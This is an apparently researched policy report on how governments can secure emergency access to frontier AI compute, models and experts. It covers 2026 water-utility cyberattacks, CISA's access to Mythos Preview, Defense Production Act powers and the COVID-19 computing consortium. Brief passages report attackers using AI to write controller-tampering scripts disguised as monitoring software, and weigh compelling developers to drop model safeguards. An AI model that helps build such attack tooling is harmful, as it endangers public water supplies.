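# Standing emergency access to frontier AI compute, models and expertise

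## What emergency access to AI means and why governments prepare it in advance

Emergency access to AI is a government's ability to obtain advanced artificial intelligence quickly in a crisis that moves too fast for ordinary purchasing. The government needs computing capacity, strong models and people who understand the models, and private companies have most of all three. Officials can request these once the crisis has begun, or they can agree the terms in advance. *Standing access* is an arrangement, made before a crisis, under which a government gets computing capacity, models or experts when a stated condition is met. *Activation* is the formal step that switches the arrangement from peacetime to emergency use.

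### A wave of attacks on water systems

In the last week of July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and utilities in at least seven states reported incidents. The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. They changed passwords to lock operators out and altered network addresses to take controllers offline, according to an alert from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps utilities and civilian agencies defend their networks. Some communities were told to boil their water, and some utilities had to run their plants by hand, MeriTalk reported in *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. Attacks like these can be carried out without AI, and one industry executive told MeriTalk that exposed controllers and default passwords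 may have been enough.

In August, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) warned that attackers were scanning the internet for badly protected Siemens controllers and using AI to write scripts that can read and change a controller's memory while passing for ordinary monitoring software. Water was among the sectors they targeted most. The agencies judged that AI had sharply cut the skill and time such work takes, but they were describing reconnaissance and preparation, which are separate from the July damage. The security firm Dragos has traced an AI-assisted intrusion somewhat further, at a water utility serving Monterrey in Mexico, where the intruder used commercial models to find a route from the office network towards the control systems. WaterWorld, in *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, reported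 that the final attempt failed and that the models had sped up known techniques without inventing new ones.

Suppose a later wave combines the two, with attackers hitting several hundred utilities at once and rewriting their scripts as quickly as defenders block them. Officials would need chips, because analyzing the control programs and network logs of several hundred plants takes a great deal of computing time. They would need a model that can find a flaw in unfamiliar industrial code and propose a repair that does not stop the pumps. They would also need engineers who know how that model fails, because it can be wrong about a flaw while sounding certain, and such errors need to be caught before they affect a working water plant.

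Little of this exists at the plants. Philip Stupak, a former assistant national cyber director, told a conference that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles, and put the number of American water districts at about 100,000 (MeriTalk, *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity*, 2026). A help centre that opened in August had heard from just over 100 systems by late November (Teale, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, 2026).

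### Compute, models and three ways to get them

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electric power used to train and run AI models. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Training* is the long and expensive stage in which the developer's machines adjust a model using huge quantities of data. It produces the *model weights*, a very large file of numbers that holds what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. *Inference* means running the model, for example to answer a question or check a piece of code. Most customers never handle the weights and instead send requests through an *API* (application programming interface), which connects their software to a model running on machines the developer controls.

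In an emergency, governments mostly need inference, because training a new frontier model would take far too long. An API is usually the quickest way to get it, but it is also the easiest form of access for a supplier to cut off.

A government can own AI capacity, contract for it or compel companies to provide it. Running public data centres with public staff gives it the most control, but the chips become outdated and other organisations still own the strongest models' weights. A contract gives it access to a developer's current models and engineers, on terms the developer has accepted. Compulsion relies on law, in the United States chiefly the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. However, companies that fear seizure may avoid working with the government.

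Any of these can be ready to use or exist only on paper. *Warm capacity* is emergency capacity that regular peacetime use keeps working, such as a data centre where government scientists run jobs every week, or an API that an agency's analysts query daily. In 2020, supercomputing centres pooled time on machines already in service for COVID-19 research. A statute that no one has applied to an AI model exists only on paper, as does an untested contract clause promising chips "on request". Such powers are still somewhat useful, because a company that knows about them will probably respond when the government calls. But nobody has yet found out which missing signature or firewall rule will delay access.

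### The delay as a sum

The time before help arrives breaks down into five parts:

delay = decision + contract + security approval + technical connection + first useful result

The table shows the calculation for a government that starts with no preparation and for one that already uses the model routinely. All the figures are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | Cold (days) | Warm (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
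| Decision | Someone with authority decides to seek help, and for what | 3 | 3 |
| Contract | Lawyers settle price, liability and permitted uses | 30 | 0 |
| Security approval | Reviewers clear the system to handle government data | 60 | 0 |
| Technical connection | Engineers set up accounts and links and move the data | 14 | 1 |
| First useful result | Staff learn the tool and produce a finding they can act on | 7 | 2 |
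| **Total** | | **114** | **6** |

Of the 108 days saved, 90 come from the contract and the security review. Faster chips would not shorten either one. Officials who had prepared nothing in advance could cut the total to 84 days (3 + 60 + 14 + 7) by running the two at the same time.

Routine use does not shorten the decision, because someone still has to judge that the emergency is real and take responsibility for acting on it. The three days this takes are under 3 per cent of the cold total but half of the warm one, so if a government has done everything else well, its own hesitation will be the largest delay left. The last term can also shrink only so far. Practised staff still have to examine the particular controllers under attack, and then somebody has to install a repair at the plant, possibly the same one to three people.

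The warm column applies only if the existing approval covers the model officials want. If reviewers approved one named version and officials need a newer one, the 60 days for approval are added back, for a total of 66 days.

CISA's experience provides a rough real timeline to compare with the invented one. Anthropic, a frontier developer in San Francisco, unveiled a model called Mythos Preview in early April 2026, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). The company withheld the model from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws, and gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations to use on their own defences. CISA was not among them, although the NSA, the country's electronic-intelligence agency, was already using the model, according to Axios's *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).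 When other agencies asked whether they could use the model, the White House budget office said it was looking into the matter, Axios reported in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

CISA, the US cyber agency, got full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview around 10 June. The White House had still not set clear rules for how the agency should use the model, a US official told Defense One (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). By 6 July, CISA staff were using Mythos to scan government code and had found a large number of flaws, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*).

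Access therefore came about two months after the unveiling, and the first useful result at most about three months after it. Nobody has published a breakdown by step, and most of the account rests on unnamed sources. The NSA was running the same model in April, so the technology was ready. The delay seems to have come from decisions and contracts, at a time when Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over being designated a "supply chain risk". Short staffing may also have contributed. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) reports that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025.

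Britain had a more direct route to access because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, already existed when Anthropic's Mythos appeared. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to the model through the institute, Axios reported in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

### Why AI strains ordinary emergency planning

Emergency planners are used to goods like sandbags, generators and antibiotics, which several firms make and a government can store in a warehouse for years.

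Few companies supply frontier models, and only one may offer a particular capability. In April 2026, for example, an agency that wanted Mythos Preview had to deal with Anthropic. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government early access to new models. The scheme is voluntary, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained, so developers can decline, and the order disclaims any intent to create a licensing regime.

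Models also go out of date within weeks or months, and access to them can be withdrawn, so an emergency plan that names one model is more fragile than a plan that names a type of generator. By mid-June, when CISA had had Mythos Preview for about a week, the model already had a successor, Mythos 5. That same month, the US government effectively banned Mythos 5 and its sibling Fable 5 through export controls, then agreed around 1 July to lift the controls, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. An agency that had built its emergency plan on either of those models would have been unsure of its access for about two weeks, for reasons unrelated to any emergency of its own.

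Finally, compute usually already has an owner and a customer. Chips earn money only while they are in use, so providers try to sell capacity in advance. A government that seeks capacity late has to outbid other customers, wait, or displace them. In a wave of cyberattacks, the displaced customers could include the security firms that are helping the utilities. The five-part sum omits the time it takes to obtain compute, which should be added as a sixth term where capacity is tight. Routine use on a small scale does not shorten this delay, because an agency with a working account for fifty analysts has no claim on the chips it would need for five hundred plants.

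### How fast will events move?

Some writers think AI itself will shrink the time available for building such arrangements. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI's contribution grows far faster. They estimate that each year the compute used in notable training runs grows about 4.5-fold, better algorithms make the same compute go roughly three times further, and improvements after training add perhaps another factor of three. Together, these gains are equivalent to training compute growing more than thirtyfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research as a whole to speed up enormously once the total work of AI systems rivals that of human researchers, and they think a century's worth of technological progress could arrive in under ten years.

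Institutions would not speed up to match faster technological progress. To convey the effect, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technology arriving at its historical pace while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They note that a key American meeting on the emergency authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, a notice period that better technology would not shorten.

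The paper warns that procurement restrictions and data privacy concerns could leave political leaders unable to use advanced AI at key moments. It recommends that governments revise or waive such requirements, agree confidentiality terms with the main providers and train staff now. This advice concerns everyday use by officials, so applying it to emergency access is an inference, though a small one. If progress were ten times faster, the hypothetical 114-day delay would span about three years of progress at the old rate, and the 6-day delay about two months.

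The opposite view is that AI will improve slowly enough for ordinary procurement to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that scaling could end, that algorithmic progress could slow, and that deep learning might matter only about as much as the personal computer or the internet. An agency buying through normal channels would then get a model slightly behind the best and have time to learn its faults. A sceptic could add that CISA got Mythos by negotiation in about two months.

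The water attacks are better evidence for the sceptic. In Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,800 people, a public works crew isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in around 90 minutes, as Noyes (2026) recounts in *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*. In their August advisory, the federal agencies mostly recommend taking controllers off the internet, patching them and controlling who can log in. Money spent on standby AI would not be available for these measures.

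MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the general doubt by treating preparation as insurance. They argue that much of it costs little if it proves unnecessary, and that by the time anyone is certain of the danger, it is too late to start. This holds for contract terms, security reviews and staff training. It applies much less to compute, because a reserved chip costs money every hour it sits idle. That is a large part of the appeal of capacity that does ordinary work in peacetime.

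Another problem with the slow-progress objection is that a crisis can develop quickly even when AI research is slow. Between 27 and 30 July, utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, and a cold start of 114 days would have been too slow to help them even if AI had stopped improving years before. Slow progress does weaken the case for paying to keep the newest model on standby, because an agency could keep last year's model approved, connected and in daily use and lose little.

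## What the Defense Production Act can compel from an AI company

Officials without a prior agreement can still try to obtain AI by legal order. In the United States they would most likely use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to help supply the Korean War. Presidents have since used it to expand missile production and speed up deliveries of baby formula, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

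The original Act had seven parts, or titles. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed three of them in 1953 and let the other four expire, including the one that let the government requisition property. The surviving titles let a president direct what companies sell, pay them to expand and demand information from them. A president who wanted to take a developer's model weights outright would have to interpret one of those powers broadly or find another law.

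### Title I: priority, acceptance and allocation

Title I contains the Act's powers of compulsion. Its central section, *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. 4511), lets the president require a company to perform a contract ahead of its others if he considers the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To secure that priority, he can require any company he finds capable of the work to accept the contract. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which means directing who gets them and how much.

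Agencies use the priority power regularly but the allocation power rarely. The government rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* by University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026). Until 1991 the allocation power covered only materials and facilities. Congress added services that year, which matters for AI because API access is a service.

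The priority power does not extend to employment contracts. An agency can order engineering support from a developer, which must then find staff to provide it, but individual engineers are free to resign. Title I is therefore worse at supplying expertise than compute or models, the other two things a government needs in an AI emergency.

The president must make two extra findings before he uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The statute requires these findings only for controls on general distribution, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents them as a condition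 for any use of Title I. On the statute's wording, a plan to ration advanced chips across the country needs the findings, but an agency's order for priority access to one model does not. The provision also refers only to "material", so it is unclear whether rationing API access would require them.

A president can make these findings quickly. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. Five days later he signed an order finding that health and medical resources, including ventilators and protective equipment, met the test. The same order let the health secretary add items to the list and control their distribution, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

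### Title III and Title VII: money and information

Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand production for national defence. Certain businesses in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia can qualify. The money could help pay for a data centre or a chip factory, but neither would be ready in the first weeks of a crisis, so Title III is mainly useful for preparing in advance.

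Congress controls spending under the Act fairly tightly. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials must notify Congress before loans or guarantees pass a cumulative $50 million, and they need an act of Congress for purchases and subsidies above $50 million for one industrial shortfall. The law also caps the uncommitted balance in the Act's fund at $750 million. Much of this can be waived in an emergency. On 27 March 2020, Trump waived a list of the Title III requirements for the duration of the COVID-19 emergency.

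Title VII contains various other powers. One lets competitors cooperate under voluntary agreements, with some protection from antitrust law. President Trump used it in 2026 to let munitions makers work together, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. Another lets the government demand information from businesses, and President Biden applied it to AI.

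In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, well above what most AI developers used at the time. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

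Rozenshtein thinks this precedent both helps and hurts an AI company. A developer would now struggle to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But Biden had asked companies only to describe their models, and Republicans called even that overreach. An order to supply a model would demand far more. A reporting duty would itself help with emergency planning, because officials could learn before a crisis which companies hold large blocks of chips and what their unreleased models can do.

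### A rated order, from issue to delivery

A *rated order* is a contract or order with a government priority rating that the supplier must fill before unrated ones. The Commerce Department runs the rating system under the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* rules, Part 700 of its regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. For example, a few days into a wave of attacks on water plants, CISA might order two months of API access to a developer's strongest model.

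CISA first needs a qualifying purpose, because ratings are only for approved programmes. Protecting water plants should qualify, because in 2014 Commerce widened the permitted purposes to include homeland security, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014).

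The order needs a rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulation. If CISA wants a fast answer, it adds wording prescribed by the Code of Federal Regulations, which says that the order is placed "for the purpose of emergency preparedness" and sets a time limit for the reply.

*Priorities and Allocations*, part of the federal purchasing rules, describes two ratings, DO and DX. A DO order goes ahead of unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. All DO orders rank equally, so if CISA and an army command both place DO orders for the same model, the ratings don't determine which the developer should serve first.

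The supplier then has a deadline for accepting or rejecting the order. The deadlines below come from the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) and the Federal Register.

| Kind of rated order | Time allowed for the reply |
|---|---|
| DO | 15 working days |
| DX | 10 working days |
| Emergency preparedness, hazard imminent | Set in the order, at least 12 hours |
| Emergency preparedness, hazard has occurred | Set in the order, at least 6 hours |

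A supplier that rejects a rated order must give its reasons in writing. The regulation lets it refuse if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or if it does not supply the item or perform the service. It can also refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years. According to the copy of the rule that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, publishes, a supplier that has sold some must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of its production that it sold in those two years, whichever is greater. A supplier that cannot meet the delivery date must offer the earliest date it can manage, and it cannot use a conflict with unrated customers' orders as a reason for refusing.

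The own-use rule matters for frontier models because developers often use a new model internally before releasing it. If only a developer's own staff use a model, the developer would have a credible ground for refusing CISA. Anthropic would have found it harder to refuse on this ground with Mythos Preview, which it had already shared with outside organisations.

If the developer accepts CISA's rated order when its machines are already full, it has to delay other customers' work. The rating gives no priority to the security firms and hospitals in the same queue, even if they are dealing with the same attack. Officials could protect them by allocating them part of the capacity, but that power is much less tested.

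The regulation requires a company with a rated order to use the same rating when it buys what it needs to fill that order, and its suppliers must do the same down the supply chain. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a company filling a DO-rated order for a navigation system must also use a DO rating to order the semiconductors it needs. In the CISA case, a developer that rents its chips would have to send a rated order to its cloud provider, whose other customers might then have to wait as well.

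The Act's liability provision (50 U.S.C. 4557) protects a company from damages that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a developer delayed a bank's work to put CISA's first, the bank would therefore have a weak claim for breach of contract. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, but the prison term would presumably deter its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

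In the hypothetical 114-day timeline for an unprepared government, a rated order shortens only the 30 days set aside for the contract. A company could still take three weeks to reply to an ordinary DO-rated order. A six-hour emergency deadline would remove nearly all of the 30 days, but officials could save the same time without it by negotiating the contract during the security review. The rating would not shorten the 60-day review itself, because the review takes place inside the government, where a priority rating has no force.

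### First place in the queue, or a block of chips

How much the government can compel depends on what it asks for. Priority in the API queue is the easy case because the agency gets the same product as other customers, only sooner. Rozenshtein describes the authority for this as well established and notes that agencies already use it to buy software and IT services. If the agency accepts the developer's standard terms, the developer has few grounds to refuse. But priority helps only when the service is congested, and the agency is still bound by the developer's usage terms.

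Access to a block of chips is harder to compel, and much depends on whose chips they are. A cloud company sells computing time to the public, so a rated order for several thousand chips for a month would be for its normal service in an unusual quantity. A developer that uses its own chips only to train and run its own models could reply that it sells no computing time. A rated order for new chips would move the government up the chipmaker's queue, but manufacturing takes months, so in a crisis officials would need chips that somebody is already using.

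To get the developer's own chips, the government would probably have to allocate the facility. The statute gives the president very broad power to do this, "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, calls this the sort of wording that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Baker has also documented how little presidents have used allocation since the Korean War, so a court faced with an order to hand over half a data centre would have very few modern cases to guide it beyond the text of the Act.

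### The existing model without its usage terms

*Usage terms* are contract conditions that limit what a customer may do with a developer's model. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, and in February he threatened to invoke the Act if Anthropic did not agree. In his analysis, published the day after that threat, Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and that the most likely demand was for Claude, Anthropic's model, without the contractual restrictions.

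Baker first asks whether the government can make a company provide something it does not already sell. Agencies including FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it can. Baker thinks the text does not go that far, and that if Congress meant companies to accept orders for products they do not ordinarily supply, the law should say so clearly. The regulation partly supports him, since by default a company may reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

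If Baker is right, the dispute depends on whether Claude without usage terms is a different product from Claude with them. The government would probably argue that it is the same product, because the weights and capabilities are the same and only the contract changes. Anthropic would probably answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers no customer an unrestricted Claude. A developer that had quietly given another customer looser terms would find it much harder to claim that no such product exists.

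Anthropic could also rely on the rule that lets a supplier refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. But Commerce can override both this rule and the one for items a supplier does not supply. A company that bases its defence on the regulation could therefore lose that defence if Commerce issues a new direction, and would then have to argue from the statute itself.

The government's best textual argument for removing usage terms is the phrase "upon such conditions" in the allocation power. If the president may allocate a service on whatever conditions he considers necessary, he can arguably require the company to provide it without usage terms. A company could reply that the phrase is about sharing out scarce supplies, as in the Korean War, not rewriting a contract for a customer that already has the service. Charlie Bullock, who has written on how the Act applies to AI,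 thinks neither side's argument is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is open but thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

The company's most general argument rests on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to use clear words when it gives the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court recently relied on the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government can reply that directing private industry is the whole purpose of the Defense Production Act, so Congress clearly authorised some compulsion. Rozenshtein accepts this, but he expects the government's case to weaken the further a demand moves from priority access to existing products.

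*Model safeguards* are limits on a model's behaviour that come from its training or from filters around it. They fall between usage terms and retraining, and they could matter a great deal in a cyber emergency, because a filter that blocks requests about attack code could also block a defender trying to understand that code. The developer can switch off such a filter without changing the weights, so the result looks like the existing model. If the developer already runs an unfiltered version for vetted security researchers, the government would have a good argument that it is ordering an existing service.

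### A retrained model

The most extreme demand would be for the developer to retrain its model to remove its trained-in safeguards. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model on new terms does. The government could argue that retraining falls under the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. He doubts that a court would necessarily accept this, especially given the major questions doctrine.

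The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which authorizes it to compel production, than the FBI did under the All Writs Act, which fills procedural gaps and gives no such authority of its own. Rozenshtein still finds the Apple cases instructive, because even with a better statute, courts may hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

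Retraining also raises an unsettled free-speech question. If a developer's choices about how its model behaves are editorial choices, forcing the developer to remove limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons compels it to express values it rejects, which the First Amendment may forbid. Legal writers disagree on whether training a model counts as expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The government could also argue that the company isn't speaking to anyone through a model used inside a military network.

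Compelled retraining also faces a practical objection, which might matter more than the constitutional one in a fast crisis. Retraining a frontier model safely requires the developer's researchers. Title I does not cover their employment contracts, and some might quit before doing the work. Testing the retrained model would take more time. An agency that needs help within days would do better to ask for an existing model with fewer filters.

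Lawyers might never resolve most of these questions, because a threat to use the Act can work without a court ruling. Baker observes that having a power can give the government enough leverage to get a result through consultation. Rozenshtein suspects that Hegseth made his threat to gain this leverage. He argues that Congress should write the rules for military AI so that nobody has to derive them from a Cold War production law. He also points out that it is hard to call a company a supply chain risk while claiming that its product is essential to the country's defence. If the government did issue an order, Bullock expects that the company would comply under protest, given the criminal penalties, and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

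### Whether the Act is in force

The Act is in force until 11 December 2026, unless Congress extends it again. It has always had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times. The Act has rarely lapsed, but it did from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. After the latest lapse, Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 and then, in the annual defence bill, to 30 September.

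The current date comes from a stopgap spending law. The Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and Trump signed it on 2 September (National Law Review, 2026). Section 2004 of the law, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026), replaces one date with another and does not change the powers.

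Almost everything a government would want in an AI emergency expires on that date, including the priority and allocation powers, Title III finance and the power to demand information. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts four sections: the bar on wage and price controls without Congress's approval (4514), the liability shield (4557), voluntary agreements (4558) and the review of foreign investment (4565). A 1975 law separately preserves the president's power to direct materials, equipment and services to maximise domestic energy supplies. With the right findings, that power might cover equipment for a power station that serves a data centre, but it would not give officials chips or a model.

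The administration is still using the Act. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that on 22 October Trump said it would invoke the law to spend $150 million on increasing gasoline and diesel production. This uses the Act's financial powers, so it has little bearing on whether a Title I order to an AI company would survive in court.

If the Act lapsed in December, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. According to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, they could arguably still place rated orders under umbrella contracts that already carry a rating. An agency worried about a gap could therefore secure a form of standing access by signing a rated umbrella contract for model access now and placing orders under it when needed.

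Congress could avoid a lapse by passing another short extension early in the winter, or by putting a longer one in the defence bill, as it did in 2018. The House passed its version of this year's defence bill in July, but the Senate has not managed to open debate on its own version, according to *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), a Holland & Knight article on Legal 500.

A House committee has also approved, by 41 votes to 0, a bill that would renew the Act to 30 September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president can now use the priority power whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill he could use it only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that he has declared, or a public health emergency that the health secretary has determined. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could restrict the executive, and that nobody had introduced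 a matching Senate bill by mid-August. In a wave of attacks on water plants, the bill would add one step, because the president would probably have to declare a national emergency before CISA could send its rated order. The bill would also make the priority power much less of a threat in a peacetime dispute over contract terms.

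## Public research computing as an emergency reserve

A government that does not want to force companies to provide computing time can start with the machines it already pays for. National laboratories and universities in the United States run publicly funded supercomputers day and night for fields such as physics, climate science and medicine. These machines are warm capacity, because they already have users, staff and login systems. In March 2020 the US government and a group of companies turned many of them over to pandemic research in about two weeks. Officials later designed a permanent version of the arrangement, but apparently nobody has built it.

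### The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium

In early March 2020 several organisations were separately offering computing time for COVID-19 research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, opened its supercomputers to virus researchers on 5 March. Google was offering $20 million in cloud credits through a Harvard institute, and the Department of Energy was setting up a programme around its own laboratories. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes how these efforts came together. The account is fairly candid, though everyone who wrote it helped to run the consortium.

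| March 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11–12 | IBM and other supercomputing groups start to discuss a joint effort |
| 17 | Dario Gil, IBM's head of research, takes the idea to the White House science office |
| 19 | The organisers ask XSEDE, an NSF programme, to handle applications |
| 22 | The application system is ready, and the White House announces the consortium |
| 23 | The website opens |
| 24 | The first proposal arrives |
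| 26 | The first project starts |

The founding members included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA, two universities and the Department of Energy's laboratories. They began with more than 300 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). CIO Dive reported that this came from 16 systems with 34,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also do most AI work. When 483 petaflops were available, the Department of Energy estimated that the same resources would have cost more than $1 billion commercially. Within several months of starting, the consortium had 43 members in North America, Europe and Asia, more than 600 petaflops and over 50,000 GPUs.

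Most of this capacity depended on one supplier. An Nvidia executive told Nextgov (*White House Expands Coronavirus-Focused Supercomputing Consortium*, 2020) that his company's GPUs delivered about 75 per cent of the combined capability of the consortium's 30 supercomputers. The figure is Nvidia's own, but it suggests that even a reserve with dozens of members can have a single point of failure in its hardware.

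Researchers anywhere in the world could apply through one web portal. Scientific reviewers judged each proposal on its likely benefit, its technical feasibility, its need for a supercomputer, the team's experience and the amount of computing required. A second committee, drawn from the organisations providing the machines, then matched each approved project with a suitable system. Finally, the researchers went through the host site's normal approval process, the only stage that required a signed agreement. This typically took a day or two, faster than the organisers had expected, because the host sites gave the requests priority.

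NSF already had the application system through XSEDE, which allocated time on academic supercomputers and was handling nearly 2,000 requests a year. XSEDE staff adapted the system for the consortium in about three days. Gil also already had White House contacts, whom he used to make the first call, according to the data-centre publication DCD. Scientific American's *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*, an opinion article supporting a permanent reserve, attributes the speed to a shared sense of urgency and "a foundation of experience and trust", built on decades of public investment.

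The members accepted a simple statement of intent instead of signing formal legal agreements. Under it, each would provide computing and expertise free of charge, at its own risk and without liability to the others. This cut the contract step of the five-part delay from weeks to days. The security step was also short, because the researchers were doing open science they intended to publish. An agency analysing the control systems of water plants under attack could copy the consortium's application process, but it would still need a secure place for the data.

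### What the consortium achieved and what it cost

The consortium reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects. By the end of 2021 these projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products. A team at the University of Tennessee used the Summit supercomputer and Google's cloud to search for compounds that might block the coronavirus. Laboratory tests then identified three already approved drug compounds that made the live virus less infectious, and two of these had reached clinical trials when Brase and colleagues wrote. At Duke University, researchers simulated air flow through a ventilator shared between patients with different levels of lung resistance. Computing time on Microsoft's cloud let them apply to the US drug regulator for emergency authorisation.

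The organisers chose these highlights. Brase and colleagues concede that the consortium's direct, near-term effect on the pandemic was "mixed", and that the projects closest to patient care did less well than those in basic science and drug discovery. They suggest this was because medical teams had less experience with supercomputers, patient data was hard to obtain and came with restrictions, and the consortium had weak links to the people treating patients and running the response. Earlier work with the National Institutes of Health, FEMA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have helped.

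The same problem could easily arise in a cyber emergency. A laboratory that already runs large models could put extra chips to use within hours, but a utility with one to three technical employees could not. Free computing would go first to the groups that already knew how to use it, unless someone had trained utility staff or assigned experts to work with them.

The effort also took resources away from other work. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint for a permanent reserve, says that the consortium placed heavy demands on its staff and delayed other science, possibly harming long-term competitiveness. The loss is hard to measure, partly because the consortium never connected its machines to a common accounting system, so its organisers lacked good data on how much computing each project used.

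Brase and colleagues would have liked permanent staff to handle proposals and advance permission to use government-owned machines in emergencies. They also regret that the consortium could support only open, publishable work. It had no formal agreements to protect companies' secrets, which probably kept out some private work on treatments. In their slides, *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, NSF officials similarly recommend placing data and software on the machines and settling intellectual-property rules in advance.

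The restriction to publishable work would be a serious problem in a cyber emergency, because a water company can't publish its control programs or a map of its network while attackers are looking for a way in. The National Science and Technology Council also listed cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection among the uses for which the consortium's model was inadequate.

### The blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve

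The council's October 2021 blueprint models the reserve on the US Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships and sailors carry commercial cargo in peacetime and can support the military in war. Computing centres would do ordinary work until a crisis, then turn over part of their capacity on terms agreed in advance. Members from government, universities, companies and nonprofits would contribute data, software and expertise as well as machines.

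A programme office would run the reserve. It would recruit members, negotiate their agreements, keep the application system working and hold at least one exercise a year. The exercises would test the software and let computing staff meet the people they would work with in a crisis, such as epidemiologists and hurricane modellers. An advisory board would periodically review the reserve's readiness.

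Under the blueprint, the programme office would run the reserve, but a separate federal body would have the authority to approve its activation. The office would write activation criteria for the crises it could foresee, along with conditions for standing down. When a crisis met the criteria, the office would start the approval process. If a crisis matched none of the prepared scenarios, the office could still ask the federal body to activate the reserve.

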